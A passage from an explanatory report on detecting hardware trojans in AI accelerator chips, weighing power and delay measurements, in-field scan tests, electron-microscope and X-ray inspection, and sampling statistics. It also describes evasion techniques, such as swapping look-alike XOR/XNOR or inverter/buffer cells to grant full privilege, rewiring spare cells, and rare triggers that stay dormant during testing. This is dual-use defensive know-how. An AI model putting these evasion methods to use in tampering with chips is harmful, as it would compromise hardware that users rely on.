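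Few companies would investigate such a chip closely. Google sends less than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to the vendor, because diagnosis can take many engineers several months. Vendors could not reproduce the problem in 36% of the returned chips. But some failures lead to better tests. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption*, Meta's Sriram Sankar says that sharing field data with suppliers helped fix a large percentage of the faults that earlier tests had missed. If many crash records contained the same 64-bit value, an engineer might eventually notice it.

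### Power measurements

A trojan uses some electricity even when the chip gives correct results. Its gates draw current when they switch, and its transistors leak a little current when idle. Engineers could therefore look for a chip that uses more power than it should.

In the 65 nm experiment, Perez and Pagliarini designed their most power-hungry oscillator to draw about 250 microwatts (µW). The H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the same trojan would account for

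0.00025 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.00000036

or about 0.36 parts per million of its power. The figure of 250 µW comes from simulation and is probably too high for the finished chips, where this oscillator ran more slowly than planned.

The difference would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between chips, since no two transistors are exactly alike. Across the 25 test chips, the fast AES core used an average of 101 milliwatts, with a spread of about 11 milliwatts either way. That spread is more than 40 times the trojan's simulated power. If H100s varied by the same percentage, the spread would be about 75 watts, or 300,000 times the trojan's power.

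A dormant trojan would be even harder to detect. Suppose an H100 loses 100 watts to leakage, spread equally over its transistors. The 46-cell trojan from the 7 nm contest, with perhaps 460 transistors, would leak about 0.6 µW, less than one part in a billion of the chip's total power.

Engineers can detect a weak signal by averaging many measurements. If each reading had a random error of 1 watt, they would need (3 × 1 ÷ 0.00025)², or 144 million, readings to make a 250 µW change three times the remaining error. At a million readings a second, this would take less than three minutes. But the method works only if they can compare periods when the trojan is on with periods when it is off. They would also have to correct for small drifts in temperature and voltage, which could easily change the chip's power by more than 250 µW.

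The trojan is most visible when the circuit around it is idle. Perez and Pagliarini acknowledge that their trojan causes a regular fluctuation after each encryption, which a specialised method could detect. A rarer trigger would make this harder. The amount of added circuitry also matters. According to the design software, their trojan increased leakage by about 26% in the slow PRESENT core, but by only 0.4% in the fast AES core. In the finished chips, leakage in the fast AES core varied by about 15% either way.

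### Measured detection rates

The clearest published detection rates come from Ngo, Exurville and colleagues (2015), in *Hardware Trojan Detection by Delay and Electromagnetic Measurements*. They tested eight copies of a 65 nm FPGA, a chip that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. They loaded each with a clean AES circuit, then with versions containing trojans of three sizes, and measured its magnetic field with a probe. The trojans stayed dormant throughout.

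To estimate how often this would fail, they assumed that the readings from clean and altered chips follow two bell curves of the same width. If *μ* is the distance between the centres of the curves and *σ* is their standard deviation, the best dividing line misses a trojan with probability

P = ½ − ½ erf(μ ÷ (2√2 σ))

where erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics. The formula gives the same probability for wrongly flagging a clean chip.

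| Trojan's size as a share of the AES circuit | Trojans missed | Distance between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 1.3 *σ* |
| 1.0% | 17% | 1.9 *σ* |
| 1.7% | 5% | 3.3 *σ* |

These rates are based on only eight chips and an assumed distribution. They are also high for such large trojans. Scaled to an H100, the smallest would have 400 million transistors. *Two Countermeasures* states that measurements of this type can typically detect trojans no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the design. Even at the 10,000 limit, the smallest detectable trojan on an H100 would have 8 million transistors, about 17,000 times the size of the 46-cell trojan.

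Sensors on the chip can get much closer to the trojan. One such sensor is a ring oscillator, whose speed changes with the supply voltage. *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2012) reports that a network of ring oscillators, placed in 40 chips made in IBM's 90 nm process, could efficiently detect stealthy trojans despite normal variation.

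In *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024), Wang, Panoff and colleagues built an array of magnetic sensors into the top two metal layers of an AES chip. The chip had 28,806 cells and came from TSMC's 65 nm process. It contained four trojans, which made up between 1.1% and 7.6% of the cells. The array detected and located all four within 10 milliseconds, using fewer than ten measurements and no clean chip for comparison.

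However, the array detected trojans only while they were active, so it can warn of an attack in progress but cannot show beforehand that a chip is free of trojans. The sensors' switches took up an extra 5% of the chip's area, which would be about 41 mm² on an H100. If one array could cover only 28,806 cells, a single SM might need up to 4,800 arrays. The customer could protect just a few security blocks instead.

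Older silicon experiments are even further from a modern accelerator. *Hardware Trojans In Wireless Cryptographic ICs* (Liu, Jin and Makris, 2013) tested a statistical detection method on 40 chips from TSMC's 350 nm process. None of these experiments used a chip close to the size of an accelerator or a process close to 3–5 nm, where Knechtel and colleagues say process variation makes physical effects harder to observe.

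### Delay measurements

Timing measurements can reveal a smaller trojan than power measurements can, because the delay along a path depends mainly on that path. UNM's course slides *Hardware Trojans II* (2018) contrast this with current measurements, which cover a large area of the chip. Engineers can measure a path's delay by repeating a test at higher and higher clock speeds until the flip-flop at the end of the path stores a wrong value.

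Ngo and colleagues did this by shortening the clock period in steps of 35 picoseconds (ps). They detected two dormant trojans, and some delays changed by as much as a nanosecond. Delays changed even on paths not connected to a trojan, because those paths shared power supply wires with it. But this experiment compared clean and altered circuits on the same board, so it avoided the variation between chips.

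Variation is less of an obstacle if the trojan is in the masks, because every chip then has the same extra delay. In the earlier example, tapping the *locked* wire added 5 ps to a path of 645 ps. If random variation between chips had a standard deviation of 5%, or 32 ps, nobody could see the change on a single chip. Averaging over 1,000 chips would reduce the random error to about 1 ps, and the 5 ps shift would be clear.

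*On Detecting Delay Anomalies Introduced by Hardware Trojans* tested this idea on 90 nm chips. Each chip had two copies of an AES circuit, identical except for several extra gates in the second. The researchers measured delays with a resolution of 25 ps and averaged them across chips. This nearly eliminated the effect of variation, so they could isolate the systematic changes that the extra gates caused.

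For an accelerator, the customer would also have to know the correct delay with an error of less than 1%. Its timing software may not be that accurate, because designers need it mainly to ensure that signals do not arrive late. The foundry supplies the transistor models that the software uses, and a dishonest foundry could alter them. The customer would also have to measure a very large number of paths, unless it already knew which ones an attacker would choose.

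### The missing clean chip

Most power and delay methods compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean. If the foundry changed the masks before making the first wafer, no clean chip exists. As Knechtel and colleagues point out, a customer that distrusts its foundry cannot rely on the same foundry for a clean chip to compare against.

Machine learning does not solve this problem. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on the power use of normal microcontrollers to flag unusual ones. This could help a buyer who suspects that someone has swapped or reprogrammed some of the parts. But if every chip used in training had the same trojan, the network would learn to treat the trojan as normal.

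Comparing different parts of the same chip avoids the need for a clean chip as a reference. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) notes that this also removes the effect of variation from one chip to the next. An accelerator seems well suited to this method because engineers could compare 132 working SMs. An SM might stand out if a lone employee had altered only that one in flattened data, but all the SMs would match if the attacker had edited the single stored copy. The method is also little help with control circuits that exist only once, which may be the most attractive targets.

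Any clean chips the customer has from an earlier revision would be an imperfect reference, because the two revisions would differ in other ways and the foundry may have adjusted its process since then. The customer could still use the old chips to check circuits it left unchanged.

### Who runs the tests

The company that runs the factory tests, whether the foundry or another firm, reports which chips passed. If dishonest, it could hide a failure. An attacker who knew the test patterns could also simulate the altered circuit beforehand to make sure it passed. A lone foundry employee might not be able to do either.

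The customer can guard against false reports by repeating the tests on its own equipment. It does not need many chips, since a fault in the masks affects every chip made with them. It can reduce the risk of receiving specially prepared samples by taking the chips from ordinary production stock. A foundry acting as a whole could in principle make clean samples with a second set of masks, but this would be expensive and involve more people.

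The customer can also run scan tests after the chips are in service. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that stores test patterns in memory outside the chip and loads them at high speed. In an earlier evaluation, its overhead was about 1% in area, 1% in power and 3% in performance while a test was running. NVIDIA, Amazon and Intel have introduced versions of it. The customer can replace the patterns at any time, so it could write new ones after manufacture, which the foundry would not have seen. These could include the rare combinations that ordinary tests leave out and run for far longer than a factory test.

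New patterns would help most against cell swaps and against triggers that depend on a few rare signals. They would be almost useless against the 64-bit trigger, because even if a chip could try 2 billion random values a second, finding the right one would take about 290 years on average.

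## What physical inspection could reveal

A trojan triggered by one 64-bit value can pass the electrical tests, but its cells are on the chip even if the trigger never fires. The customer could find them by taking a chip apart and examining it under an electron microscope.

The customer can compare the images with its own copy of the layout, so this method does not need a clean chip as a reference. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, call this a straightforward way to look for trojans added during manufacture or transport, although it requires advanced laboratory equipment and qualified experts.

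### Imaging a chip from the back

The transistors lie beneath all the wiring, so they are easiest to reach from the back of the chip. Puschner and colleagues milled silicon away from the back, removed more with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope. In the images, the vias that connect the transistors to the wiring are bright spots, and the insulation between transistors is grey.

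The microscope takes many small pictures, which software stitches into one large image. The software then has to match this image to the layout coordinates in the GDSII file. The image is mirrored because it shows the chip from behind, and stitching errors distort it slightly. After correcting for both, the software cuts out a picture of each cell and labels it with the cell type that the layout gives for that position.

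The software looks for vias where the layout shows a filler cell, because vias there suggest that the chip has a logic cell instead. It compares each of the remaining cells with a reference picture of the same cell type and flags any that look different. An analyst then checks the flagged cells by eye.

The comparison covers only what is in the customer's file, so it leaves out any blocks that the foundry inserted after tape-out.

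### Forty planted changes

Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four real chips. To reduce bias, they split into a red team that planted changes and a blue team that looked for them. The red team changed ten cells in each layout file instead of altering the chips, so the chips no longer matched their files. If the file showed a filler cell where the chip had a gate, for example, the gate looked like an addition by the foundry.

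| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. That chip had only six replaced cells, too few to give a reliable detection rate for its process. Finding three of the six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

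The result for added cells suggests that inspection would make a trigger harder to hide. The digital trojans in the 7 nm contest each had at least 25 cells. Even if an inspection had only a 50% chance of finding each cell, independently of the others, it would have about a one in 33 million chance of missing all 25. The analogue A2 trojan is only as large as one or two cells, so an inspection could miss it more easily.

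### Scaling up to an accelerator

The four chips produced 517 false alarms among 3.41 million cells, equivalent to about 150,000 per billion. The rate on the 28 nm chip alone was higher, at about 245,000 per billion.

The number of standard cells in an H100 is not public. If half its transistors were in ten-transistor standard cells, it would have four billion cells. At the 28 nm rate, an inspection would produce about 980,000 false alarms. Ten analysts, each spending ten seconds per alarm, would finish in about seven working weeks. The work would be tedious, but NVIDIA could afford it.

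Imaging is a bigger problem. The microscope needed about 37 hours per square millimetre to image 0.962 mm² of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, the H100's 814 mm² would take about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, on one microscope. The features of a 4 nm-class process are also smaller. If each pixel had to be half as wide, there would be four times as many pixels and the job would take about 14 years. The customer could divide the work among several microscopes, or use one that scans with dozens of beams at once.

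The customer could also inspect only the blocks that matter most. Imaging one square millimetre around the memory guard and other security circuits would take 37 hours at the 28 nm speed, or about six days with the smaller pixels. That area would contain at most ten million cells and produce about 2,400 false alarms, which one analyst could review in less than a day. An attacker could put most of the trojan elsewhere, but part of it has to connect to the circuit it attacks.

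Inspecting a second chip would help remove false alarms. Dust and debris accounted for 161 of the 517, or about 47 per million cells. Dust should fall on different cells on each chip, while a trojan in the masks is in the same place on every chip. If dust affects cells at random, only about two cells in a billion would be dusty on both chips. Other false alarms may recur on the second chip, for example if two types of cell look similar.

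### Cells with opposite functions that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images of the 28 nm chip to find out whether the three misses were due to blur, which a better microscope would fix, or to a cell library in which different cells look alike.

The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. The 28 nm images were too noisy for a single brightness threshold to pick out the vias, so the software gradually lowered the threshold and recorded how long each bright spot stayed separate before merging with another. Vias appear as bright spots with sharp edges, which stay separate much longer than spots caused by noise.

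For each type of cell, the software took up to 50 examples from the chip and lined them up. It kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so a speck of dust on one example had no effect. It then compared different types of cell that have the same width, because an attacker can swap these without moving their neighbours:

similarity = matching vias ÷ all vias

Two vias match if the distance between them is less than half the process's minimum feature spacing. If 12 of 16 vias match, the similarity is 0.75. A similarity of 1 means the two patterns are identical by this measure.

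The average similarity between cells was between 0.35 and 0.37 at 90, 65 and 40 nm, and 0.5 at 28 nm. The 28 nm library had five pairs of cells that had different functions but a similarity of 1. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pairs at 65 nm scored 0.97.

Most of the closest pairs have opposite functions. Four of the five at 28 nm consist of an inverter and a buffer, whose output is the same as its input. The fifth is an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which always give opposite outputs. The 40 nm pair consists of a cell that always outputs 1 and a cell that always outputs 0.

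Better images would therefore not have solved the whole problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in newer processes, because tighter designs have more regular patterns. But they studied only one library per process, and none below 28 nm, so this remains a prediction for the libraries used in accelerators.

### A better comparison method

Dorschel and colleagues also used the via patterns to look for trojans. Their software flags a cell if it matches another cell type clearly better than the type named in the layout. Dust lowers the match with every type by a similar amount, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm.

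On the original test, this method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. The table compares false alarms only for replaced cells.

| Process | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 |

The new method did badly at 65 nm because the software misidentified bright marks in the images as vias. The older method compares whole images and was less affected by these marks, so Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both. At 28 nm, the new method would produce about 62,000 false alarms per billion cells. Analyzing that chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual checking.

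The perfect score is partly luck, because the red team chose its replacements at random. To test the hardest cases, Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs of cells in each library and checked whether the software would notice if one replaced the other. At 28 nm, it missed a large share of the swaps for the five identical pairs. At 90 nm, it missed almost none, except for the one identical pair.

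### A backdoor made from look-alike cells

Dorschel and colleagues then designed a trojan that uses only these swaps. They laid out Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor, with the 65 nm and 28 nm libraries. Ibex checks whether a program has permission to use protected memory and control registers. Replacing three XNOR gates with XOR gates in the 65 nm version, or swapping two cells between inverter and buffer in the 28 nm version, made the check always give permission, so any program had the highest level of privilege.

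The replacement cells had their connections in the same places as the originals, so no wires had to move. The processor was designed to run at only 50 MHz, and the researchers tested the trojan only in simulation. They also knew the design, so the experiment does not show how easily a foundry could find the right two or three gates in an accelerator.

The customer can prevent this attack by not using any cell that has an indistinguishable opposite. An attacker could still take the excluded cells from the library, but they would not match any cell in the customer's layout. At 28 nm, this meant excluding nine types of cell, each in eight versions, which increased the processor's area by 0.013%, its delay by 0.047% and its power use by 0.022%. For an H100 that uses 700 watts, a 0.022% increase would be 0.15 watts. These increases could be larger for an accelerator, because a fast chip has less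 timing slack and may depend more on particular inverters and buffers.

A customer with access to the library's layout can calculate the similarities without imaging a chip, and needs to do so only once per library. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to give each type of cell a unique via pattern. NVIDIA appears to draw some of its own cells, so it could do this itself for those cells.

### How electrical tests fill the gap

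Dorschel and colleagues did not test whether electrical tests would catch their swaps. They assume that detecting the swaps electrically would be very hard, which seems too pessimistic for swaps that are always active.

Suppose an attacker replaces the inverter in the memory guard with a buffer that looks the same from the back. The NOR gate now receives *request* instead of its opposite, so the guard grants access only when there is no request and the memory is unlocked. The guard's output is then wrong in two of the three scan patterns described earlier. In general, any pattern that could detect a stuck output on the original gate would also detect its replacement by a gate with the opposite output. A second swap could hide the error in some patterns, but probably not in all of them.

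A swap is more likely to go undetected in a block without scan chains, but even there a simple test could reveal it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried to use something forbidden.

Electrical tests and microscope inspection complement each other. Simply swapping cells for look-alikes tends to fail the electrical tests. An attacker can pass them by adding a trigger that rarely activates, so the trojan stays dormant during testing, but this normally requires extra cells that a microscope can find. Dorschel and colleagues say that a trigger made only from swapped cells would need far more replacements and much more sophistication.

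### Changes that the view from the back misses

An image of the cells does not show the wiring above them, so an attacker can avoid detection by changing only wires. For example, the attack that makes multipliers wear out early leaves every cell in place. An attacker could also wire up spare cells, which the customer expects to see in the image.

| Change | Visible in ordinary images from the back? | Other ways to find it |
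|---|---|---|
| Added logic cells | Yes | — |
| Swap for a cell that looks different | Usually | Scan test |
| Swap for a look-alike cell | No | Scan test |
| Cut wire | No | Scan test, or images of the wiring |
| Rerouted wires or rewired spare cells | No | Images of the wiring |
| Changed doping | No | Images that show doping contrast |

To check the wiring with an electron microscope, the customer would have to remove the metal layers one at a time and photograph each. A leading-edge chip has more than a dozen of these layers, which multiplies the imaging time. The software also has to compare complicated shapes instead of small spots. Dorschel and colleagues note that the mixture of materials in these layers makes the chip harder to prepare.

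Detecting doping changes requires images that show the type of doping. Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of this kind to be expensive and difficult to obtain for a whole die.

Backside power delivery will make inspection from the back harder. In the processes used for the H100 and Rubin, the power and signal wires are all above the transistors. TSMC's A16 process instead puts the main power wires underneath. An inspector would have to remove this metal to reach the transistors, without damaging the thin layer of silicon that holds them. The new power connections might give some cells more distinctive patterns, but the public images come from older processes and can't be used to check this.

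### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through all the layers of a chip, so they can show the wiring and the cells in one three-dimensional image. Ptychography, the method used for the finest images, moves a narrow X-ray beam across the sample and calculates an image from how the X-rays scatter. It normally requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays.

In 2017, Mirko Holler and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of an Intel processor at a resolution of 14.6 nm. By 2024, researchers at the same institute had reached about 4 nm, fine enough to show individual transistors in a modern chip. However, both experiments used a tiny piece cut from the chip, and the 2024 piece was only a few micrometres across.

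A related X-ray method works on a flat chip, so nobody has to cut out a piece. In 2019, Holler and colleagues thinned a chip and used the method to image a 300-micrometre square, then examined a circle 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 18.9 nm. Covering an H100 would take about 9,000 of those squares, or almost 650,000 of the circles. X-ray imaging is therefore suited to checking one suspicious block, where it could reveal changed wires without anyone removing the layers one by one.

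Infrared imaging is much cheaper, and because infrared light passes through silicon, an inspector could check every chip without destroying any. But the light's wavelength is about 1,000 nm, far too long to show single transistors. The inspector could confirm that the large blocks are in the right places but would probably miss a small trojan.

### How many chips to inspect

If the foundry makes only one set of masks and the trojan is in it, every chip has the trojan and the customer needs to inspect just one. Each H100 mask holds only one copy of the design, so even the dies on a single wafer cannot differ. A lone employee who alters the layout before the foundry makes the masks therefore cannot limit the trojan to some of the chips.

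A foundry acting as a whole could use a second set of altered masks for some of the wafers. If a fraction *p* of the chips contain the trojan, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For *p* = 1%, 95% confidence requires

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

so the customer would have to inspect 299 chips.

| Share of chips altered | Chips needed for 95% confidence |
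|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if an inspection always finds the trojan. If inspections found it only half the time, the customer would need 598 chips instead of 299. The chips must also come from many production lots. All the dies on a wafer come from the same masks, so 299 chips from five wafers would provide little more evidence than five chips.

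At the imaging speed for 28 nm chips, imaging one square millimetre on each of 299 chips would take about 11,000 hours, or 15 months on a single microscope. Imaging all 299 completely would take more than a thousand years. Inspection is therefore practical for detecting tampering that affects every chip, but much less practical if the foundry alters only a small share. To alter only some chips, the foundry would have to pay for extra masks, and it could not control which customers received the altered chips unless it knew where each lot was going.

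### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) web page *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two reports, published on 25 August 2026, about threats to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for a particular purpose. One report catalogues the threats, and the other gives best practices for the first of three levels of assurance. The NSA sets the level according to how much the country would be harmed if the system containing the chip failed or was subverted, and how important the chip is to that system.

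The guidance is for US defence programmes and does not bind a company such as NVIDIA. According to Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, defence programmes must use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver. If any of the work is done outside that system, the programme should do additional validation. It has to assess its own threats and can choose among several ways to reduce them.

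According to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026), the catalogue has 18 categories of threat. The reports rate each threat by the access, technology and money an attacker would need, how valuable the effect would be, and how reliably the attacker could aim it at a particular target and time. A trojan that wears out everyone's chips would score poorly on targeting, while one that a chosen signal can activate would score higher.

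PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* says that the first level requires checks on the layout after tape-out, to make sure nobody has removed protections against leaking secrets. PQShield sells such protections, so it has an interest in this reading. Such a check could expose a lone employee who altered the file. Rambus, Jamison and PQShield do not mention any requirement to take finished chips apart.

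NSA has not yet published its ASIC guidance for the second and third levels. In its earlier series on reprogrammable chips, the first level covered cheap attacks through a single point of access, and the third, described in *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), added expensive but feasible attacks. If the ASIC series follows the same pattern, a foundry that made a second set of masks would probably belong at a higher level than the first.

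Rambus also reports that the new guidance mainly covers packages with a single die and excludes firmware. The H100's package also contains stacks of memory, and Rubin has two computing dies, so the guidance would only partly apply to them. Experts from industry, universities and government listed guidance for AI hardware among their priorities at a workshop in January 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026).

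### What accelerator makers do

No accelerator maker is publicly known to compare its finished chips with its layouts to look for trojans, although the necessary skills exist. Chip companies regularly cut into failed chips to find defects, and commercial laboratories take apart competitors' products. In 2023, the Canadian firm TechInsights examined the processor in a Huawei phone and found that it came from a 7 nm-class process. But such work usually covers a few small areas and does not compare every cell with the designer's file.

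NVIDIA or another maker could be doing these inspections privately. It would have good reason to keep the details secret, because an attacker who knew which blocks it imaged could hide the trojan's larger parts elsewhere.
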